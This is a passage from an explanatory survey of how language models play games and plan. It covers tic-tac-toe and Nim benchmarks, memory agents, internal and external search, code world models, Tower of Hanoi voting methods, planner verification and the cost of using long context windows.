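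In *Who is a Better Player* (2025), Zhou, Cao and colleagues held three round-robin tournaments among 20 models. The tic-tac-toe results formed cycles, such as one model beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. The largest cycle included 19 of the 20 models. Each pair met only once per tournament, so luck and the advantage of moving first probably help explain the cycles.

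Models that reason in writing can still play tic-tac-toe badly. Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) quotes a tester who repeatedly beat o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with the same strategy in one chat. The tester urged o1 to stop repeating its mistakes, but its changes seemed random, and some were mirror images of moves that had already failed. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move away from winning. Sotala takes failures like this as evidence that language models generalise poorly. One chat with one old model is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it does show that a model may not learn from its past mistakes even when they are in its context window.

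Also in 2025, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-5 about "rotated" tic-tac-toe, in which the players turn the empty board 90 degrees before they start. Rotating the board makes no difference to the game, yet GPT-5 discussed how it might affect the players. The exchange tested what GPT-5 wrote about tic-tac-toe more than how well it played.

### Nine models against a perfect opponent

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) ran a much larger test with a program called PlyBench. The program describes the position and legal moves in words, and the model replies with its move. Each model played 100 games against each opponent, moving first in half of them. The perfect opponent used minimax and chose at random among equally good moves so that games would vary. The models ran at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes them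 write more before they answer.

Rada and Lisý counted how often each model chose a move that minimax could have chosen. They left out positions in which every legal move was equally good.

| Model | Optimal moves | Draws | Losses | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
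| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano's 12 percent error rate and its failure to draw 24 of 100 games are two measures of the same play. Against a perfect opponent, a single mistake loses the game, and later moves aren't counted because they are all equally bad. With one mistake in each of the 24 lost games, a 12 percent error rate implies about 200 counted moves in total, so each game had only about two decisions that mattered.

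Rada and Lisý had placed GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 in their top group, based on other public tests. That grouping predicts the results only loosely, since GLM-5.2 did no better than the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All three top models now have successors, and tic-tac-toe can reveal little more about the strongest models when one of the older ones drew every game. Gemini 3.1 Pro may still make an occasional mistake, since its results are compatible with a true rate as low as 98.3 percent.

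GPT-OSS did worse against Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) than against minimax, a stronger opponent. MCTS evaluates a move by playing many partly random games from the resulting position, and its evaluation is sometimes wrong. GPT-OSS drew 68 games against MCTS and forfeited 23 through illegal or unreadable moves, compared with 8 forfeits against minimax. Rada and Lisý suggest that MCTS's mistakes led to positions that were rare in the model's training data.

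### The same game in disguise

Tic-tac-toe is so familiar that a model might play from memory. To check this, Rada and Lisý disguised it. In one version, the players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit on a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
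```

In the position examined earlier, Alice would hold 2, 6 and 9, and Bob would hold 7 and 4. Bob's winning fork is now 3, which threatens both 5 (7 + 3 + 5 = 15) and 8 (4 + 3 + 8 = 15). A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. Another is framed as a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

Most models played the first number game as well as the ordinary one, or better. GPT-5.4's share of optimal moves rose from 98.1 percent to 100, and Qwen 3.5's from 94.9 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any version. Some of the weaker models played worse in the harder disguised versions. With 5 added to each number, GPT-OSS's share fell from 90.1 percent to 77.9. In the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's fell from 95.6 percent to 70.3 and Qwen 3.5's from 94.9 to 72.1.

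Rada and Lisý conclude that the models' mistakes come mainly from their reasoning as they choose a move, and that faulty memory of familiar positions can't fully explain them. Their best evidence is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's play in the harder number game. The model named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries, yet 99.1 percent of its moves were optimal. This is suggestive, though a model may recognise a game without naming it. The river story also shows that some models' play depends heavily on how the prompt presents the game. These models played worse in that version even though they wrote much more, with Flash Lite going from about 2,200 tokens per move to 8,800.

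### Nim and Connect Four

Rada and Lisý ran the same test on Nim, in which players take stones from piles. The piles started with 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, and the player who took the last stone lost. In binary, these numbers are 001, 011, 101 and 111, and each column contains an even number of ones, so the player to move will lose against perfect play. A good move restores this pattern after the opponent breaks it, except near the end, when only piles of one stone remain and a slightly different rule applies.

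The models played Nim better than tic-tac-toe. Even GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 95.5 percent of the time, and all three top models played perfectly against the perfect opponent, winning the 50 games they could win. Rada and Lisý think it is easier for a model to apply a known formula than to search through threats and blocks.

Connect Four has no such short formula. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. The three top models each played ten games against an MCTS program, and none won a game. On average they made 10.3 moves before losing, whereas a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both sides. They won all their games against random play, so they knew the rules.

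Ten games per model is a small sample, but the contrast with tic-tac-toe is large. With seven columns open, the next six moves can go 7⁶ = 117,649 ways. A model can write out the 24 continuations of our tic-tac-toe position, but it cannot write out that many. It needs to judge well which few lines of play to examine, or use a program that can examine them all.

### More reasoning and more training

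The simplest way to improve a model's play at tic-tac-toe is to let it write more. Rada and Lisý tested two models at three levels of reasoning effort against the perfect opponent:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano: optimal moves | 73.1% | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 nano: tokens per move | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini: optimal moves | 75.8% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5 mini: tokens per move | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |

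The second step up helped much less than the first and used more tokens. GPT-5.4 wrote only about 800 tokens per move and played better than either. Seven thousand tokens is ample room to list all 24 continuations of the fork position several times, so GPT-5 nano had enough space but did not use it well.

Written reasoning doesn't always help a small model. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 positions from each of the four games in TTT-Bench. Reasoning clearly raised the model's accuracy on the ordinary board but did little in the other three games, and sometimes lowered its accuracy. With reasoning, the model also tended more to pick the same move each time it saw a position, even when that move was bad. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference and then writes arguments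 that strengthen it.

The best prompt found by an automatic method raised Qwen3-8B's rating, but the model still rated well below a simple program that wins if it can, blocks if it must and otherwise follows a default rule. Further training on moves from a perfect solver raised the model's accuracy substantially, especially in positions it had seen during training.

An even smaller model improved through trial and error. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters that learned from rewards for single moves and then played whole games. Before training, the model forfeited 121 of 160 games through illegal or unreadable moves. Afterwards it forfeited none of 154, and 77 percent of its moves were optimal. Learning to choose single moves therefore carried over to whole games, but the model still played far from perfectly. It drew all 16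 games against one fast commercial model but lost 84 games to stronger ones.

### Supplying the best moves

Another approach leaves the weights alone and puts helpful examples in the context window. Banfi and Gamage (2026), in *LLMs for Game Theory*, tried this with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. Before each move, a program found similar boards in a database and added them to the prompt with their best moves. The program could also make the model follow several lines of reasoning when it was uncertain. It measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

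H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. H is close to 0 when one token has almost all the probability, and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. The program fetched more examples and started more lines of reasoning when H was higher.

The scores below are wins minus losses, as a percentage of games.

| Reasoning | No examples | With examples | Calls to the model per game, with examples |
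|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −11.6% | −2.8% | 4 |
| Several lines when uncertain | −4.1% | +9.5% | 48 |
| Full tree of moves and replies | −2.7% | +9.8% | 188 |

Examples alone added 8.8 points, branching under uncertainty alone added 7.5, and the two together added 21.1. This fits Seth Herd's argument that added parts strengthen one another. The main practical gain was a reduction in calls, because branching only when uncertain did about as well as the full tree with a quarter as many.

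However, the examples already contained much of the answer. The database held about 20 percent of all possible boards, each with a best move from minimax. Banfi and Gamage also trained the lookup system to treat two boards as similar if they had the same best move, so a model could do well by copying the move from the nearest example. They describe this training as free of supervision on optimal moves, but their formula uses those moves as labels.

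The gain from branching without examples is better evidence about reasoning, but it is small compared with the likely error, since an average of 100 games can easily be off by several points. The scores are also odd, because 100 games worth +1, 0 or −1 should give a whole percentage. The opponent's strength is unclear too. Banfi and Gamage call it suboptimal, and their formula for its choices, as printed, gives the best opening move a probability of about 1 percent. A score of +9.5 percent against such a weak player would not be impressive.

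### Learning from lost games

Rada and Lisý's own agent, REAPER, has to find good moves without a solver's answers. It keeps a store of positions from its past games and works as follows:

1. Before each move, the program fetches the eight stored positions most similar to the current one. It puts them in the prompt along with a short list of general rules.
2. The model makes a plan, works through any subtasks and chooses a move.
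3. After the game, the model reviews every move. It judges whether the move was sound when played and whether it helped or harmed the result.
4. After a batch of games, the model condenses its reviews into about 20 rules, which must be general principles and may not refer to particular positions.

The third step addresses credit assignment. A player who loses after four good moves and one bad one needs to know which move to change. Rada and Lisý built a simpler memory agent for comparison, which gave every move in a lost game the same bad mark. REAPER can instead store the four good moves as examples to follow.

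Rada and Lisý ran both agents with GPT-5 nano at medium effort, because high effort left less room for improvement. Each run had 100 practice games in five batches. After each batch, the agent played 50 test games with its memory frozen. Over ten runs, REAPER finished with draws in 86.8 percent of its test games, and the simpler agent in 81.8 percent. A version of REAPER that reviewed its moves but wrote no rules reached 82.6 percent. Most of REAPER's advantage came from the rules, although the rules depended on the reviews.

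GPT-5 nano alone drew 76 games in 100 in Rada and Lisý's main test, but it ran at high effort there, while REAPER ran at medium effort. REAPER still did better and wrote fewer tokens per move by the end, although its practice games and reviews required extra computation. Rada and Lisý do not give a draw rate for the model alone at medium effort. If each game has two important decisions, the model's 84.3 percent rate of optimal moves at that effort would imply about 71 draws in 100, since 0.843² ≈ 0.71. On that estimate, the simpler agent gained about 11 points over the model alone, and REAPER's additions brought 5 more. Some of the 11 points may come from the planning step rather than memory, because the agents can call the model several times for each move.

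Small details of the software made a large difference. Rada and Lisý first adapted Memento, an existing memory agent for answering questions and using tools, with as few changes as possible. It drew no games, mostly because it made illegal moves or wrote replies that the program could not read. They also had the model describe each position in words and used the description to search the memory. This lowered the draw rate because the model described the same board differently at different times, so the search missed exact matches.

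Tic-tac-toe suits this sort of memory unusually well because the same positions keep coming up. When the current position was already stored, REAPER's search by board position retrieved it almost every time. In a task where situations rarely repeat, the method would have to rely mostly on the general rules, and Rada and Lisý leave open how well it would do in larger games.

Tic-tac-toe also barely tests memory over a long task. The board shows everything that matters, so a player who has forgotten every earlier move can still play perfectly. Even REAPER's practice games would fit in a modern context window, since 100 games at a generous 500 tokens each come to 50,000 tokens. REAPER's memory therefore helps by selecting and condensing useful experience rather than by keeping information that no longer fits. The models that lost to minimax were given the whole position, so a longer window would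 not have prevented those losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same information and drew all 100 games without stored memories or a search program.

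## Planning: reasoning in text or handing the search to a program

Planning means choosing actions by predicting where they lead. A planner needs a world model, which predicts the situation that follows an action. It also needs ways to propose promising actions and to score situations before the end, and a control procedure that decides which sequence of actions to examine next and when to stop. Minimax uses the simplest version of each part. It proposes every legal move, scores only finished games and examines everything. That works for tic-tac-toe but takes far too long in Connect Four, where the top models in Rada and Lisý's test could not win a game against a program that searches selectively.

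In internal search, an LLM proposes moves, predicts their results and scores them itself by writing out possible lines of play in its chain of thought. In external search, an ordinary program controls the process and calls the model for each of these steps. The model can also write the environment's rules as a program, known as a code world model, which a conventional search algorithm then uses to plan.

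| | Internal search | External search | Code world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts results | Model, in text | Model or a game engine | Code written by the model |
| Proposes actions | Model | Model | Code that lists the legal moves |
| Scores situations | Model | Model | Random playouts, or a formula written by the model |
| Controls the search | Model | Program | Program |

### Search inside and outside the model

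In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of search around one network. They trained MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex (a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board). MAV can list the legal moves in a position, with an estimated chance of winning for each, and write the position that results from a given move. The estimates it was trained on came from strong game programs, such as Stockfish for chess.

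The external search is a form of MCTS that uses MAV's estimates instead of random playouts:

1. The program asks MAV for the legal moves in the current position and their values.
2. It follows a path through the tree of positions examined so far, favouring moves that look good and moves it has seldom tried, until it reaches a new position.
3. MAV writes out the new position, its legal moves and their values.
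4. The program passes the best of these values back along the path and updates its estimates.
5. After a fixed number of these simulations, it chooses a move.

If MAV returns text that the program cannot read, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it. Such faults are rare. Even on random chess boards unlike any in normal play, MAV wrote the next position correctly 99.6 percent of the time.

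The table gives playing strength on the Elo scale, with a separate scale for each game. Plain MCTS without MAV counts as zero.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1542 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | | |

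A player who is d points stronger should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. The 340 points that 2,000 simulations add in chess therefore correspond to a score of about 88 percent against MAV without search. The gains in Connect Four and Hex are a little overstated because the figures without search come from a cruder way of reading MAV's estimates, which lowered its rating by 50 points in chess and 65 in Chess960. For Hex, a game engine also supplied the rules, because MAV had not learned to track the board well enough.

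Schultz and colleagues describe the chess play as Grandmaster level. They estimate a rating of 3209 with 2,000 simulations and 2923 with none. They warn that the ratings with search are not accurate, because the scale comes from fast games between chess programs and MAV with search is too slow to play at that speed.

MAV learned internal search through further training on search trees written out as text. Each example lists the best-looking moves, the positions they lead to, the replies and their values, and then the final choice. After this training, the model writes the whole tree in one response. In one chess position, it first ranked the wrong move highest, then looked one step further along its top three moves and switched to the only one that wins. Its chess rating rose as the trees grew, up to the largest size tested, which was four moves wide and two deep.

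A transformer can therefore learn to run a search without an outside program. The results do not show whether internal or external search makes better use of computation, because it was measured in tokens for one and in simulations for the other. Both kinds of search also depend on MAV's value estimates, which it learned from programs that already played very well. No equivalent of Stockfish exists for planning a business or a research project. MAV works only on games, and Schultz and colleagues call it an open question how to build good value estimates for general conversation.

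### Writing the rules as code

A code world model needs no expert estimates. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, set up their agent as follows:

1. The agent plays a few games at random and records every position, move and result.
2. An LLM reads the written rules and these records. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next position, recognise the end of the game and give the score.
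3. A test program replays the recorded moves through the code. When a test fails, the LLM receives the error message and revises the code.
4. When the code passes every test, or the allowance for revisions runs out, MCTS uses it to plan each move.

The LLM can also write formulas for scoring unfinished positions. No correct scores exist to check these against, so a tournament between the formulas decides which one the search uses. For card games, the LLM writes another function that estimates the hidden cards from what the player has seen. The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the ten were invented for the study.

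*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) found the same pattern with models from the GPT-5 family. In Connect Four, MCTS using code the model wrote beat the model choosing its own moves, 29 games to 1. All the model calls in the study cost about $2. The LLM has to get the rules right once instead of every move, and a test can find many of its mistakes before play begins.

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that models can describe a game better than they play it. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write code for them. Automatic filters kept 126, and the code was correct in all ten that the researchers checked by hand. Yet o1 won only 36 percent of its games against trained opponents that used search, and models without written reasoning won 7 to 10 percent. The comparison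 overstates o1's coding ability, since the filters had already removed most of the broken games. The opponents were beatable, since stronger versions of the same agents beat them in 91 percent of games.

Passing the tests does not guarantee that the code is right. Aguilar Martín took a small board game and added a tiebreak rule that decides about half of all games between competent players but only 2.5 percent of random ones. Code without this rule could pass every test on random games. A planner using such code won 40.4 percent of its games against one with the true rules, compared with 49.5 percent when both had the true rules. The expected damage follows a simple formula:

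danger = loss of playing strength × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule, and N is the number of test games. With r = 0.025, the chance that no test game triggers the rule is 60 percent for 20 games and 8 percent for 100.

More examples did not fix the code. The models encoded the rules in the written description but did not infer the missing rule from recorded games that showed it. Choosing better test games does help. In another small game, 2,000 random games failed to reveal a fault, but 1,999 random games plus one played by a competent planner with the true rules did. Code world models therefore suit environments that someone can describe fully, but they are much less proven where the agent has to discover the rules.

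### Long plans and the Tower of Hanoi

Search helps an agent find a plan, but the agent must also carry it out, and Millidge's point about accumulating errors applies to every step. If each step is independently right with probability p, all s steps of a plan are right with probability p^s.

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because adding a disk roughly doubles the length of the plan. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty. To have an even chance of finishing the 20-disk tower, a model could average no more than one error per 1.5 million moves or so.

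In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on easy versions. Written reasoning helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. The models also wrote less reasoning near the point of failure, although most were well below their 64,000-token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

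Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tests confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, listing every move for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. Some models also wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. In River Crossing, another puzzle, several pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. The versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

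The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the objection about length is weaker, because an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures begin well before the limit and that there were few trials with programs. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may be reproducing one from its training data.

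Compounding error explains much of the sudden drop. A model that makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time, at any number of disks, will finish five disks 73 percent of the time, eight disks 8 percent of the time and ten disks 0.003 percent of the time. But a constant error rate cannot explain everything. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is rarer in the training data.

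Other models from 2025 showed similar drops. In *BeyondBench* (2025), most models with public weights did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more.

### Voting on every move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk tower without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not produce long reasoning, and asked it for one move per call. The prompt contained the solution method, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call.

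The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance of accepting the right move is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of finishing the tower:

| Lead required (k) | Each answer 99% reliable | Each answer 99.9% reliable |
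|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | Practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

Each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 100 or 1,000, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length. Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of roughly one in a thousand for GPT-4.1 mini and required a lead of three votes (k = 3).

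Splitting the task into single moves matters as much as voting. If each call had to write 1,000 moves, hardly any call would get them all right, and the program would need far more calls to find an answer with enough votes. With 99 percent accuracy per move, the cost would be about 23,000 times higher, according to the paper's formula.

The calculation assumes that repeated attempts at the same move fail independently. If the model's most likely answer is wrong at even one step, more votes make that answer more likely to win. In two early runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, which was consistent with independence. In the full run, however, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Many of these cases involved long or badly formatted answers, so the program discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens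 or broke the format, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

This result shows that a weak model can carry out a very long plan if a program keeps track of the position and corrects errors. It gives little evidence about whether the model can find a plan, because the prompt supplied the method. Voting is also easier here than in most work, because every step has one right answer and the program can compare answers exactly, whereas two good paragraphs or experiments seldom match.

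### One instruction at a time

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, also feed a model small pieces of a task, but they train a small network for each puzzle and do not use voting. Their design, Chain of Computation, keeps a list of instructions in external memory. In each cycle, the network reads one instruction and writes any moves or new instructions, along with a pointer to the next instruction to read.

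For the Tower of Hanoi, the instructions follow the standard recursive method. "Move three disks from A to C" becomes three instructions: move two disks from A to B, move the largest disk from A to C, and move two disks from B to C. The network only has to repeat such replacements until every instruction moves a single disk.

They also tested Blocksworld, in which the player rearranges stacks one block at a time, and the Pancake Puzzle, in which the player sorts a stack by flipping the top part of it. After training on 500 random problems of each size from 5 to 40 pieces, the networks solved every new test problem in both puzzles. In a harder version of Blocksworld that starts with several stacks, they solved 99.89 percent of the problems. Networks trained on only five problems of each size solved none of the 40-piece tests in standard Blocksworld or the Pancake Puzzle.

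The pointers were a weakness on the Tower of Hanoi. The system solved 92 percent of towers with up to 15 disks when 5 percent of the instructions were held out of training, but only 41 percent when half were held out. Most errors came from arithmetic on instruction numbers that the network had not seen. Futuhi and Sturtevant replaced the numbered list with a stack, in which the network always reads the top instruction and puts new ones on top. This version, which needs no pointers, solved every tower from 1 to 20 disks with 15 percent of the instructions held out.

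The stack makes a million moves much more manageable. For 20 disks, the recursive method never needs more than 39 waiting instructions. There are also at most 120 different instructions to expand, because there are 20 possible heights and six ways to assign the pegs. The network always picks the most probable token, so it answers the same instruction the same way every time, and one correct answer to each is enough, as with Schuurmans's 29 prompts.

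Here too, the designers supplied the algorithm through the training examples. The loop did not help a model without that training. In a related test, a network searched mazes with a stack and solved 449 of 450. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 778 times larger, failed every maze in the same loop, usually at the first step, and its written reasoning did not help. Chain of Computation is good evidence that a transformer can execute a planning algorithm reliably, but it does not show that a general model will devise one or keep to one it reads in a prompt.

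### Outside verifiers and the latest planning scores

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, made the best-known case for keeping part of planning outside the model. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that LLMs are good at suggesting plans but cannot guarantee that the plans work, and that further training on planning problems only turns planning into a kind of approximate recall. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and colleagues, therefore proposes a system in which the model suggests a plan and an outside verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the verifier's criticism goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. The model can also translate plans between formats and help people write down the rules that the verifier uses.

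A verifier of this kind checks each step of a plan against a set of rules, often written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The rules state what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. If a plan has a truck deliver a package that nobody has loaded, the verifier finds the unmet condition. A sound verifier never accepts a plan that breaks the stated rules, but it cannot ensure that the model will find a good plan. A missing rule can also make its results wrong, as happened with the code world model in Aguilar Martín's experiment.

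Recent results contradict the claim that LLMs cannot plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since updated with newer models, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested LLMs without tools on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has since been superseded, solved 245, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner and the best conventional planner tested.

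To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, which doesn't affect a conventional planner. The table shows how many of the 45 problems per domain each system solved.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
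| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

These problems are far larger than those behind the early pessimism. PlanBench, a common older test, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, while these have up to 477. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Approximate recall does not explain results like these well, though it may still contribute. Even with the names replaced, Gemini often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the names were replaced.

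The model's lead may come more from using good methods than from better search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked everything onto the table and then built the goal from scratch, a simple method that a general-purpose planner doesn't have. In Sokoban, which has no such method, the planner did better. Miconic does not fit this explanation, because carrying passengers one at a time would work there, yet Gemini solved nine fewer problems than the planner. The planner also used far less computing power, running on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per problem.

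The other half of Kambhampati's argument holds up. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a program called VAL was needed to identify the valid plans. Anyone who acted on the plans without such a check would be wrong about a third of the time. Conventional planners also have a clear advantage when the task requires the shortest possible plan, because some can guarantee finding one.

Smaller models are further behind. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to eleven models with at most 27 billion parameters. The scores were consistent with two separate abilities. The first, judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, improved with model size and with written reasoning. Neither did much to improve the second, which is judging which situations are reachable and which conditions every successful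 plan must meet at some point.

Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for recording the positions still to explore, those already visited and the dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use the files, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary written reasoning. The models still had to control the search themselves, and the files were not enough to make them do it well.

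A language model can hand the search to a formal planner, but how much this helps depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), the model produces a PDDL description of the problem and a planner solves it. On four sets of PlanBench problems, this raised GPT-5 mini's average from 76.6 percent to 91.6 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 100 percent on three of the sets, far above its results without the planner. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent with or without the planner, a difference of 0.1 points. These PlanBench problems are small, however, so the planner might still help Gemini 3 Flash on problems with hundreds of blocks.

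## Working within the context window and moving past its end

An agent carrying out a long plan soon accumulates far more text than the plan itself, and all of that text increases the computation needed for each later token.

### How attention works and why length costs money

To weigh the influence of earlier tokens, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far and gives each a score z, which is high when the two match. It then turns the scores into weights:

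weight of token j = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The output is a weighted average of the tokens' values. The weights add up to 1, so if one passage gets more attention, the rest get less.

Software stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, but it must still read all of them for each new token. The work for one token therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, and the work for the whole text grows with the square of that length, as *The Efficiency Frontier* (2026) notes. Ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

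The actual cost rises less steeply, because these comparisons are only part of the computation. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured three models with public weights on data-centre chips. Expanding the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of each generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Some designs reduce computation by limiting part of the network to recent tokens. Google's Gemma 4, for example, mixes layers that attend to only the last 1,024 tokens with layers that attend to the whole context.

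### How much of the window a model can use

The newest models can find a passage almost anywhere in a long text. In one test reported by OpenAI, a model has to reproduce the right one of eight similar passages. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on texts of up to a million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent on the same two ranges.

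Many models from earlier in 2026 did much worse. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on retrieval, reasoning, code and other abilities. They gave each model one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million, and the second score was 24.3 percent lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 8.5 percent, and the worst model's fell 60.5 percent. The decline also varied by ability within a single model. GPT-5.2 remained nearly perfect at learning from examples in the prompt, but its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47. Some of the decline may reflect missing text, because the test software cut out the middle of any input too long for a model's window.

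Retrieval is also the easiest task to do with a long text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two harder abilities, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out the result of a long series of changes, such as the cup swaps discussed earlier. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from their past games. The 30 models tested did about as well at retrieval in long texts as in short ones, but some lost up to 80 percent of their score on the harder tasks as the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, even leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were often no better than a naive guess at tracking cups, coins or market orders.

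The rules of the test explain part of this. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, although an agent could easily track the cups by writing a ten-line program. They also allowed only about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The proofs about chains of thought show that a chain about as long as the input is enough to track the cups, and 16,000 tokens is far shorter than that. One Qwen model was copying out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at number 817. Doubling the allowance did not help, but even 32,000 tokens is short for an input of 128,000.

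The pattern-learning results are harder to excuse, since more examples should make prediction easier. Some strong models improved as the input grew to a moderate length, then declined as it grew further. Others settled on a bad rule too soon. In a market-forecasting task, for instance, GPT-OSS-120B checked two examples, decided that the answer was always the last number in the data, and ignored the rest of the input.

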